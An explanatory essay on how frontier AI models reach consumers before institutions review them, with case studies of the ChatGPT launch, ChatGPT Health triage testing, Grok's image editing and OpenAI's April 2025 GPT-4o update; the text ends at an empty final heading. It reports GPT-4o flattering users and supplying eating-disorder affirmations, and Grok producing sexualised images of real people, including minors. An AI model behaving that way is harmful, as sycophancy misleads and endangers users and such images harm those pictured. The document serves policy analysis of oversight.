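# When capable AI reaches users before institutions can review it

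## Routes to users and points of review

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the best-known ones. Consumer release means offering such a model directly to individuals through an app or website. A nurse or teacher can open an account and start using the model on launch day, before the hospital or school that employs them has reviewed it. Regulators have often not reviewed it by then either.

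Some review still takes place at checkpoints, which are points before or during release when someone can examine a model and change, delay or stop its use. Developers test their own models before launch. They may also give a small group access first, or decide who may connect software to the model and for what purpose. An organisation that buys a model for its staff can inspect it before signing a contract, and government bodies in the United States and Britain test some models before release. How much these checks can achieve depends partly on how the model reaches people.

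### Four routes

A developer can publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters it learns in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, alter it and pass it on without the developer being able to monitor them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research for policymakers, treats such a release as irreversible. Hosting sites can take down their copies, which deters casual users, but nobody can recall copies people already hold.

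With an API (application programming interface), the model's weights stay on the developer's computers. Other companies' software sends requests to the model and gets answers back, so a customer of a travel site may be talking to a model without knowing whose it is. The developer keeps a good deal of control after launch. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists four options: updating the safety filters, monitoring usage, revoking access and shutting the system down.

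Hospitals, schools and companies also buy models for their staff or clients, either from the developer or inside a larger product such as a records system. The model usually still runs on someone else's computers. The buyer can ask questions before signing a contract. However, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that organisations deploying a model may have less expertise and money for testing than its developer, and no access to the developer's proprietary information.

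People can use a consumer app as soon as they make an account, and no one else has to buy it for them. The developer runs the model and controls the interface, so it can change the product overnight without anyone else's approval. Developers often release one model through several routes at once, so a restriction on one route doesn't cover the others.

### Solaiman's gradient of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places access to generative AI systems on a scale of six levels. Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts published models, based the scale on systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022.

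| Level | What people outside the developer get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and sometimes no word that the system exists | Gopher (DeepMind) |
| Gradual or staged | Successive releases, with time for study in between | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
| Hosted | Simple questions and answers through a set interface | Midjourney, ChatGPT (OpenAI) |
| Cloud or API | Requests from their own software, sometimes further training | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
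| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | OPT-175B (Meta) |
| Fully open | All components, including training data and code | BLOOM (BigScience) |

Outside researchers can audit a system more thoroughly when its release is nearer the open end of the scale, but the developer can do less about misuse. Nearer the closed end, the developer keeps control, and influence over the technology becomes concentrated in a few rich companies. Solaiman found that releases of the more powerful language models had mostly moved toward the closed end since GPT-2.

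Gating, or choosing who gets access, is a separate decision. A developer can gate a hosted model, an API or even a download. Gating a download is weak, though, because an approved researcher can pass the weights to a colleague who wasn't approved. Systems also move along the scale. OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 as a hosted product and added an API seven months later.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a newer seven-level scale of release options. It separates APIs that only answer requests from those that let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples). Staged release is no longer a level, which makes sense because staging is a schedule that can end at any level. The downloadable levels matter for frontier models too. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year.

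Openness is a poor guide to how many people a model reaches. ChatGPT is two steps from fully closed, yet anyone who can type can use it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is free to download, but running even a compressed version takes at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, according to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025). The paper therefore separates release, which makes a component available, from access, which is whether people can use it. *Beyond Release* also reports that easy interfaces have enormously lowered the barrier for people outside the AI field, including those with bad intentions and little technical skill. More users also give the developer more to monitor. Any description of a review needs to include the number of people exposed as a separate item.

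### Four questions about a checkpoint

The same four questions apply to every checkpoint:

1. Who looks?
2. What can they examine?
3. What power do they have to change or stop the release?
4. How many people are exposed before they look?

A reviewer's power to act does not necessarily match how much it can see. An outside tester may see a great deal but have no power to stop anything, while a buyer can refuse the product after seeing little more than a demonstration.

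For the approval of new drugs, all four questions have strong answers. In the United States, a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new drug. *Step 4* of the agency's public guide to drug development describes the review. A medical officer and a statistician examine the clinical data, and a pharmacologist examines the animal studies. The company must submit everything from the earliest laboratory work to the last trial, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data. Once the application is complete, the review team has six to ten months to reach a decision. It can require more studies or refuse approval, and the company can appeal.

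Drug trials expose more people at each phase. The FDA's *Step 3* gives 20 to 100 people for the first phase, up to several hundred for the second and 300 to 3,000 for the third. The agency can halt a trial that puts participants at unreasonable risk, though it rarely does. About 70% of drugs go on from the first phase, 33% from the second and 25 to 30% from the third, so six or seven in every hundred pass all three. Some of the others drop out because they do not work, rather than because they are unsafe.

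The American system of drug approval was shaped largely by thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Under a 1938 law, a manufacturer could sell a drug in the United States if the FDA did not act within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's medical officer, refused the thalidomide application for lack of reliable evidence, and the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* records that the drug never went on the American market. In other countries, thousands of children were born with malformed limbs. But the company had already supplied the drug to 1,200 American doctors without the FDA's knowledge, and the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* counts 17 affected births in the United States. In 1962 Congress required manufacturers to get FDA approval before selling a drug. Kelsey had the expertise and the power to refuse thalidomide,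 but people were still exposed because the company supplied it before the FDA had finished its review.

After a drug is approved, another body often reviews it before it reaches patients. UCSF Health's *Pharmacy & Therapeutics Committee Charter* sets up such a body for a San Francisco hospital group. Its physicians, pharmacists and nurses weigh the evidence on each medicine, maintain the formulary (the list of medicines the hospitals use) and advise the medical board. Insurers can also decline to pay for a drug. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, calls doctors and insurers an important second line of defence where the FDA's review was not rigorous enough.

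Schools choose software through a looser version of the same process. If a district wants a new reading program, a few teachers, an administrator and someone from the IT office might watch a demonstration, read the supplier's privacy terms, perhaps try the program in two classrooms, and then decide for every pupil. They probably cannot inspect the code, and other districts may have used the program for years, but pupils do not get it in class unless this committee approves it. The pupils have no seat on the committee. AI Now Institute makes the broader point that organisations often procure AI systems to use on other people, who usually have less power. A committee can therefore serve pupils badly. But when a pupil uses a chatbot on a phone, the committee does not review it at all.

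### Where the comparison with AI fails

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing future AI models only after they were proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). But the executive order that President Trump signed in June states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

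Most software has never needed regulatory approval before release. According to AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?*, American regulators usually let technology onto the market and step in after harm, often because a journalist, researcher or whistleblower has found a problem. There are exceptions, such as the FDA's review of medical devices that contain AI, but general chatbots did not need such approval. Releasing them directly to consumers instead bypasses the review that a buyer, such as a school or hospital committee, would do. An "FDA for AI" would be a new institution, and its supporters have to make the case for creating it.

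A drug also comes with an intended use. The FDA asks whether it is safe and effective "for its intended use in the population studied", so researchers know which patients to recruit and what to measure. A general-purpose model, by contrast, drafts letters, writes code, explains fractions and answers questions about chest pain. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that established risk management begins by stating what a system is for. They argue that with frontier models, decision-makers must also consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, and that the methods for doing so remain immature. AI Now Institute concludes that FDA-style review suits a particular application better than the underlying model. A hospital can test a program that summarises discharge notes on real notes, but there is no equivalent test for everything people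 might ask a general-purpose model.

Carpenter and Ezell identify other conditions that drug approval relies on. The regulator can identify the product, because a molecule is the same in every trial. A model's behaviour changes with fine-tuning and with the software around it, so it is hard to say when a modified model counts as a new one. Drug reviewers also know many of the harms to look for and have decades of statistics on liver damage, for example. Nobody has a comparable list of harms for frontier AI, let alone their probabilities. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail or cause harm, tends to find the kinds of failure they already had in mind. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

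Approval may be possible, but it suits some areas better than others. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) makes the case for cybersecurity, where a model either exploits an existing software vulnerability or does not. That is a fair argument for a cybersecurity threshold, but it does not help with medical questions such as chest pain.

Timing is also a problem, because a model that waited as long as a drug for approval would no longer be at the frontier when it was released. By the FDA's figures, the three phases of drug trials can take from under two years to more than six. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of frontier AI, training a frontier model takes several months.

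A hosted model is easier to recall than a drug. Its developer can switch it off for everyone at once, whereas the FDA needed a nationwide campaign to get thalidomide back from doctors. Drug regulation is also weaker after approval than its reputation suggests. By one count that Carpenter and Ezell cite, companies made 85 commitments to run follow-up studies on drugs approved in 2008 and had fulfilled only 26 of them five years later. Checks during release could therefore be more useful for hosted AI than for drugs, provided that somebody is watching and has the authority to act, but they come too late for models whose weights have been published.

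The main launches in this history are these:

- 2019: OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months.
- 2020: OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API.
- 2022: OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public.
- Summer 2026: Anthropic shut down Claude Fable 5 for some weeks after the US government imposed export controls, and then restored it with new safeguards.
- Summer 2026: OpenAI delayed the wider rollout of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

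## What a direct consumer launch leaves out

A developer generally does not need anyone else's approval to launch a model to consumers. It tests the finished model, decides that it is good enough and connects it to the app. Engineers often switch the model on for a small share of accounts, check that the servers can handle the load, and raise the share until every account has it. Users find the new model in a menu or get it as the default. They accepted the terms of service when they opened their accounts, perhaps years earlier.

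When AI reached people by older routes, someone else usually had a say in how it was used. When OpenAI first sold access to GPT-3 through its API, its staff reviewed what each customer had built before the customer could offer it to the public. The reviewers worked for OpenAI, but they were judging a specific product with a purpose and an audience, and they could reject it. People who open a chatbot don't submit their plans for review, and the same person may ask for a soup recipe and, two messages later, about a lump in their neck.

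A consumer decides alone, usually in a minute or two and after seeing only the product, whereas a purchasing committee decides for a whole hospital or school. A consumer who turns the product down doesn't change anyone else's exposure to it.

A direct consumer launch also leaves out the professional who is accountable for the result. A doctor who uses a model to draft a discharge letter can check the draft against the patient's condition, and may face a complaint if the letter is bad. When a patient asks the same model a question at home, only the patient is in a position to notice a wrong answer, and they often know too little medicine to do so.

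### ChatGPT in November 2022

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, and almost nobody at the company expected much of it. Will Douglas Heaven, in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), reports that staff saw it as a "research preview" of a more polished version of two-year-old technology, and hoped to use public feedback to fix some of its flaws.

According to one press account collected by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI shelved ChatGPT in autumn 2022 to concentrate on tools for particular fields, then changed its mind in November after those tools failed to catch on among its own staff. According to another account, which Willison had quoted earlier, the launch was so quiet that many employees outside the project, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had happened. Those who did know ran a betting pool on how many people would use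 ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it reached a million users within five days. The betting pool story comes from a single unnamed employee, but it fits what Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review: "we've been surprised, and we've been trying to catch up".

OpenAI's business customers could already use similar models through the API. The consumer launch brought the technology to a new audience, who needed no programming skill or money to use it. A review of only the model's abilities would have found little to worry about beyond what OpenAI was already selling.

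Institutions reacted to ChatGPT after their members had started using it. New York City's education department blocked it on school devices and networks in early January 2023, about five weeks after launch, but students could still use it on their own phones over a mobile connection. In May, the schools chancellor, David Banks, dropped the policy and said that the initial fear had overlooked the technology's potential.

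Italy's data protection authority had stronger powers, and on 31 March 2023, 121 days after launch, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models, and that nothing stopped children from signing up. It also cited a leak, eleven days earlier, of some users' conversation titles and payment details. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users and reopened it on 28 April with an age check, fuller privacy notices and a form for people to object to the use of their data. The regulator was able to force changes to a product already on the market, but it first acted four months after launch, and its order applied only in Italy.

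Use has kept growing since. OpenAI reported over 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026. By early December, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion, of whom more than 100 million paid, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified messages from consumer accounts and found that 73% were unrelated to work in June 2025, up from 53% a year earlier. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which gave them data no outsider has. The study left out business accounts, so the non-work share across all use would be somewhat lower. An employer's review can still catch staff who use personal accounts at work, but it doesn't cover someone asking about a rash at home.

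### Counting exposure

A simple way to compare releases is to multiply the number of people with access by the number of days until the developer corrects a fault:

exposure (in person-days) = people with access × days until correction

| Situation | People with access | Days | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot in one organisation | 1,000 | 30 | 30,000 |
| Fault in a large consumer product | 500 million | 4 | 2 billion |
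| The same fault at ChatGPT's size in December 2026 | 1.2 billion | 4 | 4.8 billion |

Four days is realistic for a quick correction. OpenAI took about that long in April 2025 to withdraw a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users. Even so, the product with 500 million users exceeds the pilot's full month of exposure in about five seconds, and after four days it has nearly 67,000 times as much.

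Most people exposed to a product never run into a given fault, so exposure is not the same as harm. Suppose a fault appears once in every 10,000 person-days. The pilot would produce about three cases, which might be enough for an alert nurse to report it, while the consumer product would produce 200,000 in its four days. If the fault appears only once in a million person-days, the pilot has about a 3% chance of producing even one case, and the consumer product produces around 2,000.

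A pilot without incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If nothing goes wrong in *n* independent observations, a statistical rule of thumb puts the true rate below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 30,000 person-days, that limit is one in 10,000. At that rate, a product with 500 million daily users could produce 50,000 cases a day.

The inputs are rough. Weekly users are only a stand-in for people with access, and many of them do not open the app on a given day. The number of days is more informative when split into the time it takes for someone to notice the fault, for someone with authority to believe them, and for engineers to fix it. With a hosted model, the fix may take only hours, so most of the delay comes from the first two steps.

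### ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space inside ChatGPT where users could connect their medical records and data from fitness apps. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a waitlist and a small group of early users, none of them in Britain, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. It also reports that more than 260 physicians had worked with the company over two years and had given feedback on model answers over 600,000 times. OpenAI therefore had plenty of medical expertise before launch, but it had chosen the physicians itself, and its account does not say they could stop a release.

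The FDA showed little interest in stepping in. The day before the announcement, its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the agency would limit its regulation of wearable devices and of software that supports healthy lifestyles, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health To Connect Medical Records, Wellness Apps*. OpenAI had stated that the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". A statement like that distances a product somewhat from medical regulators, but it has less effect on what users ask.

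*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how well the product judged urgency. A group based mainly at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York ran the test between 9 and 11 January, two to four days after the announcement. They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms (or, in some cases, raised a false alarm), and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This made 16 variants of each of the 60 cases, or 960 answers. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct level, or a range of two where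 both were reasonable.

The product did best in the middle of the urgency scale, where the patient should see a doctor within weeks, and got 93% of those answers right. It did worst at the ends. In 83 of 128 answers to non-urgent cases, it recommended more urgent care than necessary, mostly a scheduled visit. In emergencies, 33 of 64 answers (52%, the figure the news reported) under-triaged the patient, recommending less urgent care than the physicians had. All 33 told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

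That figure is based on only two illnesses. One was an asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and the other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health got the urgency right in all 128 answers.

The researchers also checked when the banner directing suicidal users to a crisis line appeared. For an imagined 27-year-old patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, it appeared in all 16 variants that gave only symptoms and in none of the 16 that added normal lab results. Across 14 versions of seven such scenarios, it appeared for only four. It appeared more reliably for a patient with no method in mind than for patients who had one.

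Pulse Today, a British magazine for family doctors, reported that OpenAI welcomed independent research but said the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. The objection has some merit, because the researchers made ChatGPT Health answer with a letter from A to D and told it not to ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier models on the same 60 cases in different formats. On the four emergency cases behind the 52% figure, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. When the patient wrote in everyday language, the models under-triaged 50% of the time if they could answer freely and 21% if they had to answer with a single letter.

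Much of that spread came from scoring. In free text, the models typically told the asthma patient to go to urgent care or the emergency department that day, within hours. The scale had no level for "today", so the AI judges marked this advice as the 24-to-48-hour option. The benchmark classified the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, as needing to go to the emergency department at once, but a physician who checked some of the answers disagreed.

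Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the models through an API rather than through ChatGPT Health, which was not available in Australia. Their results show that 52% is a poor estimate of how often the product fails in real emergencies, but not that the product is safe. I would put more weight on the crisis banner, since it either appears on the screen or does not, and no judge has to convert a written response into a letter.

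The exam-style prompt produced that result too, but it is hard to see why normal blood tests should stop a crisis line from appearing, whatever the prompt's format.

The study came out on 23 February, 47 days after the announcement. According to its abstract, ChatGPT Health had reached millions of users by then, whereas OpenAI later described the early testers as a limited group. The difference matters less than it seems, because people could get medical advice from ordinary ChatGPT. Over 230 million people a week were already asking it about health, according to OpenAI's January announcement. Even among people who had the dedicated space, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside it, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The waitlist controlled who could connect their records. If ordinary ChatGPT shared the faults, which Ramaswamy and colleagues did not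 test, the exposure over those 47 days was on the order of ten billion person-days.

The product has changed considerably since. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), published in June, reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model free users get, is better at recognising when someone needs urgent care. It also reports that OpenAI's automatic monitors flagged possible factual problems in 71% fewer health answers than two months earlier. OpenAI made these measurements itself. On 23 July, after what it describes as extensive testing by physicians, it began opening Health to all adult users in the United States and stopped requiring them to use the separate space. By then, 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health.

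Newer outside tests have had mixed results. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 answers to high-risk questions about breathing problems, compared with 8 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. The Mount Sinai test used different cases, so the fall from 52% to 8% does not measure improvement. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) records 23 missed emergencies. The chatbot rated its confidence as high in all of them, so a user could not have identified the bad answers by how sure they sounded.

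### Grok's image editing

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is available on his social network X. On 29 December 2025, Newswav reports, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs. Users could have Grok remove people's clothes, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Grok posted the results on X, where anyone could see them and researchers could count them.

Within a week, the European non-profit AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), an analysis of over 20,000 images. Of these images, 53% contained people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people presented as women. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger.

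One of two larger estimates that followed came from The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*. Reporters ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and the newspaper estimated that at least 41% of them, about 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

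The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. It used AI to help classify them and counted 12,995 sexualised images of adults or children, which scales up to an estimated 3,002,712 across the full set, according to the table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000.

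The two estimates are more consistent than their headline figures make them look. CCDH's total of three million includes men and children, and its figure for women alone was almost two million over eleven days, close to the newspaper's 1.8 million over nine. Sampling error hardly affects the three million total, but it matters more for the images of children, where the 101 cases found are consistent with a total of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The larger uncertainty is in what counts as sexualised. Neither estimate is a count of victims, since some images may show consenting adults or people who do not exist. Even if a large share of the images were excluded for these reasons, a very large number would remain.

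| Days after 29 December | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 | AI Forensics published its count |
| 11 | X restricted the feature to paying users |
| About 14 | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation; Indonesia and Malaysia had announced blocks |
| 16 | X added technical limits on undressing people; California's attorney general opened an investigation |
| 17 | 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X |

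The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that people without a subscription could still edit images after X said its first restriction had shut them out. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that some images stayed available at their direct web addresses after the posts were removed. The exposure formula leaves out these effects because they continued after the day of correction. It also counts users, but most of the people harmed were those in the photographs, who had not agreed to any terms of service. Some had never used Grok.

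Regulators had strong powers but used them late. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) notes that Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. The regulator opened its investigation only after X had made the first restriction. Public outrage, and the image counts that added to it, probably had more effect in those two weeks than the law. At CCDH's average rate of about 270,000 sexualised images a day, Grok would have produced roughly a million in the four days between AI Forensics' report and the first restriction.

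The slower legal work has continued. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. In October, Ofcom was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation, nine months after opening it.

### The case for releasing directly

Many people have no institution that would review a model on their behalf, or have one that serves them badly. Healthcare Dive reported that when ChatGPT Health launched, OpenAI's Fidji Simo argued that overloaded doctors find it almost impossible to look beyond the immediate problem. OpenAI quotes an early user with several overlapping conditions who turned a scattered medical history into a timeline to share with a physical therapist. OpenAI chose that testimonial, but the need is clear enough. A hospital committee would probably never have bought this tool,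 because it buys software for the hospital.

Waiting also has a downside, and the same exposure arithmetic applies to it. If 300 million people go without a useful tool for 30 days, they lose nine billion person-days of its benefits. The size of that loss depends on what they would turn to instead, which might be a search engine, a worried relative or nothing. OpenAI had a panel of physicians compare GPT-5.5 Instant's answers with answers written by other physicians, and the panel rated the model's higher. But OpenAI sells the model, and the comparison covered only written answers, while a doctor in a clinic can also examine the patient. Still, anyone who wants a review before release needs to account for the people who go without the tool in the meantime.

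Supporters of direct release also argue that some faults only show up in wide use, which OpenAI gave as a reason for the 2022 preview. A pilot of 1,000 people will usually miss a rare fault. Real users also do things nobody planned for. OpenAI learned from its early testers, for example, that people bring up their health while planning dinner. Open access lets outsiders test a product too, as the Mount Sinai researchers did with ChatGPT Health through its ordinary web interface. If OpenAI had sold it only to hospitals, outside researchers might have taken much longer to find the fault in the crisis banner.

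The argument about access is strong for health advice, where the person taking the risk is usually the one who stands to gain. It is weaker for Grok, which people used to undress strangers in photographs. The harm fell on the people pictured rather than on the users, and it is hard to name an unmet need that the images served.

The argument about hidden faults is weaker, because neither fault was rare. Ramaswamy and colleagues found the problem with the crisis banner in a few hundred prompts over three days. Grok was producing about 190 sexualised images a minute, so a tester who had typed the obvious request before launch would very likely have got one. Finding these faults took outsiders with access and a reason to look, but it did not take hundreds of millions of users. A few dozen testers could have found both before launch if the companies had let them in and waited for the results.

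## The developer's own review before launch

When a model goes straight to consumers, the developer's own review may be the only one. Such a review does well on three of the four questions about a checkpoint. The developer's staff can examine everything, including the training data and unreleased versions, they can change the model or hold it back, and they review it before the public is exposed to it. The review is weak on the question of who the reviewers are, because they work for the company that earns money from the launch, and any outsiders they bring in see what the company chooses to show them.

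### How a review runs

The large developers follow roughly the same steps, and OpenAI has published a fairly detailed account of its own.

Capability tests measure whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. For cybersecurity, staff might give the model a piece of well-defended software and record whether it finds a way in. They then compare the results with thresholds set in advance. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" needs such safeguards even during development. Before a 2026 launch, OpenAI explained that one way for a model to count as Critical in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A low score is weaker evidence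 than a high one, because the testers may not have found the prompt or tools that would bring the ability out.

Red-teamers look for failures that a fixed test would miss. OpenAI (2024) reported that more than 70 outside experts red-teamed the original GPT-4o, and its staff turned the weaknesses in early versions into tests for later ones. Developers also work with specialist evaluators. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, names METR and Apollo Research and mentions tests by the American and British government institutes. Outside evaluators depend on the developer for access and time, and the developer is free to ignore their advice.

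The results then go to an internal safety group. At OpenAI, this is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments. The group recommends what safeguards a release needs. Management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

For a major launch, the developer usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card typically comes out on launch day, so outsiders can check the developer's reasoning only after it has decided to launch. The developer also decides which launches need a card. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it told TechCrunch that it would not publish one because the model was not a frontier model.

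### Who can stop a launch

OpenAI's management normally makes the final decision on a release. The Safety Advisory Group can object but cannot block it. The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power and can delay a release until the company has dealt with its safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had the company confirm that the committee could halt a release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press soon afterwards that it could ask for delays, but would not say whether it ever had.

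A company can also bypass a review board. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India. A joint Microsoft and OpenAI safety board was supposed to approve such tests, but it had not reviewed this one. Microsoft denied this to The New York Times in 2024, then confirmed it after the newspaper published the story.

Most developers' written rules are vague about who can refuse a launch. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The policies often didn't make clear who made the final decision or held a veto, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic's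 policy described in detail a role like that of an executive responsible for risk.

These scores are for written policies, and a company might review its models more or less carefully than its policy requires. The standard is also demanding for a young industry, although Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company adopting the best practice already found among its peers would reach 54%. A vague policy is still a practical problem, because an outsider can't tell whether the company has broken it. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own published frameworks, but a commitment worded with a phrase like "may consider" is difficult to violate.

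### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's review failed publicly in April 2025, when the company released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them when it should not have. GPT-4o then ran ChatGPT for most users, and OpenAI had already made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since launching it a year earlier. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's unusually frank explanation, acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

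The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. In one change, OpenAI added a reward signal, a score used in training to rate a model's answers, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

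An invented example shows how training can favor flattery without anyone intending it. Suppose training scores each answer on a weighted average of quality and popularity. An honest answer gets 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for popularity, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If popularity makes up a tenth of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.63. If it makes up half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70. The flattering answer comes out ahead whenever popularity makes up more than 40% of the total.

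OpenAI then put the update through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it measured | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on prepared questions about maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | How the model feels to use | Some testers thought its behaviour slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No specific test for sycophancy |
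| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

In an A/B test, a company gives some users the new version and others the old one, and compares how the two groups respond. The developer's test measured what users liked, and people often like flattery, so even a larger sample could not have distinguished a better model from a more flattering one. The developer had also rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings during training, then counted the same kind of rating as evidence that the training had worked.

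None of OpenAI's expert testers formally reported sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Several testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update that had scored well because a few experienced people had a bad feeling about it. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI thought the update was subtle and did not announce it in advance, but users noticed. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article by the training company DeepLearning.AI, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff agreed that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing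 instructions the model gets before every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The withdrawal worked well, as it can with a hosted model. The company's most experienced testers had seen a sign of the fault before launch, but the review still failed because the company had no rule for acting on a sign it could not measure.

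OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its review process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to announce even subtle updates with their known limitations. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the later account, it also explained why nobody had stopped the release.

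Nine days before the rollout began, OpenAI's new *Preparedness Framework* dropped persuasion from the severe risks the company tracks. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that downgrading deception was a mistake. Another safety researcher thought the terms of service could deal with malicious persuasion, which is hard to test for before release. Keeping the category probably would not have caught the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI had designed the category for people who use a model to manipulate others, and the update flattered users without anyone directing it to. Stelling and colleagues found a similar gap across the industry, where most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already listed.

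### Faults caught before launch

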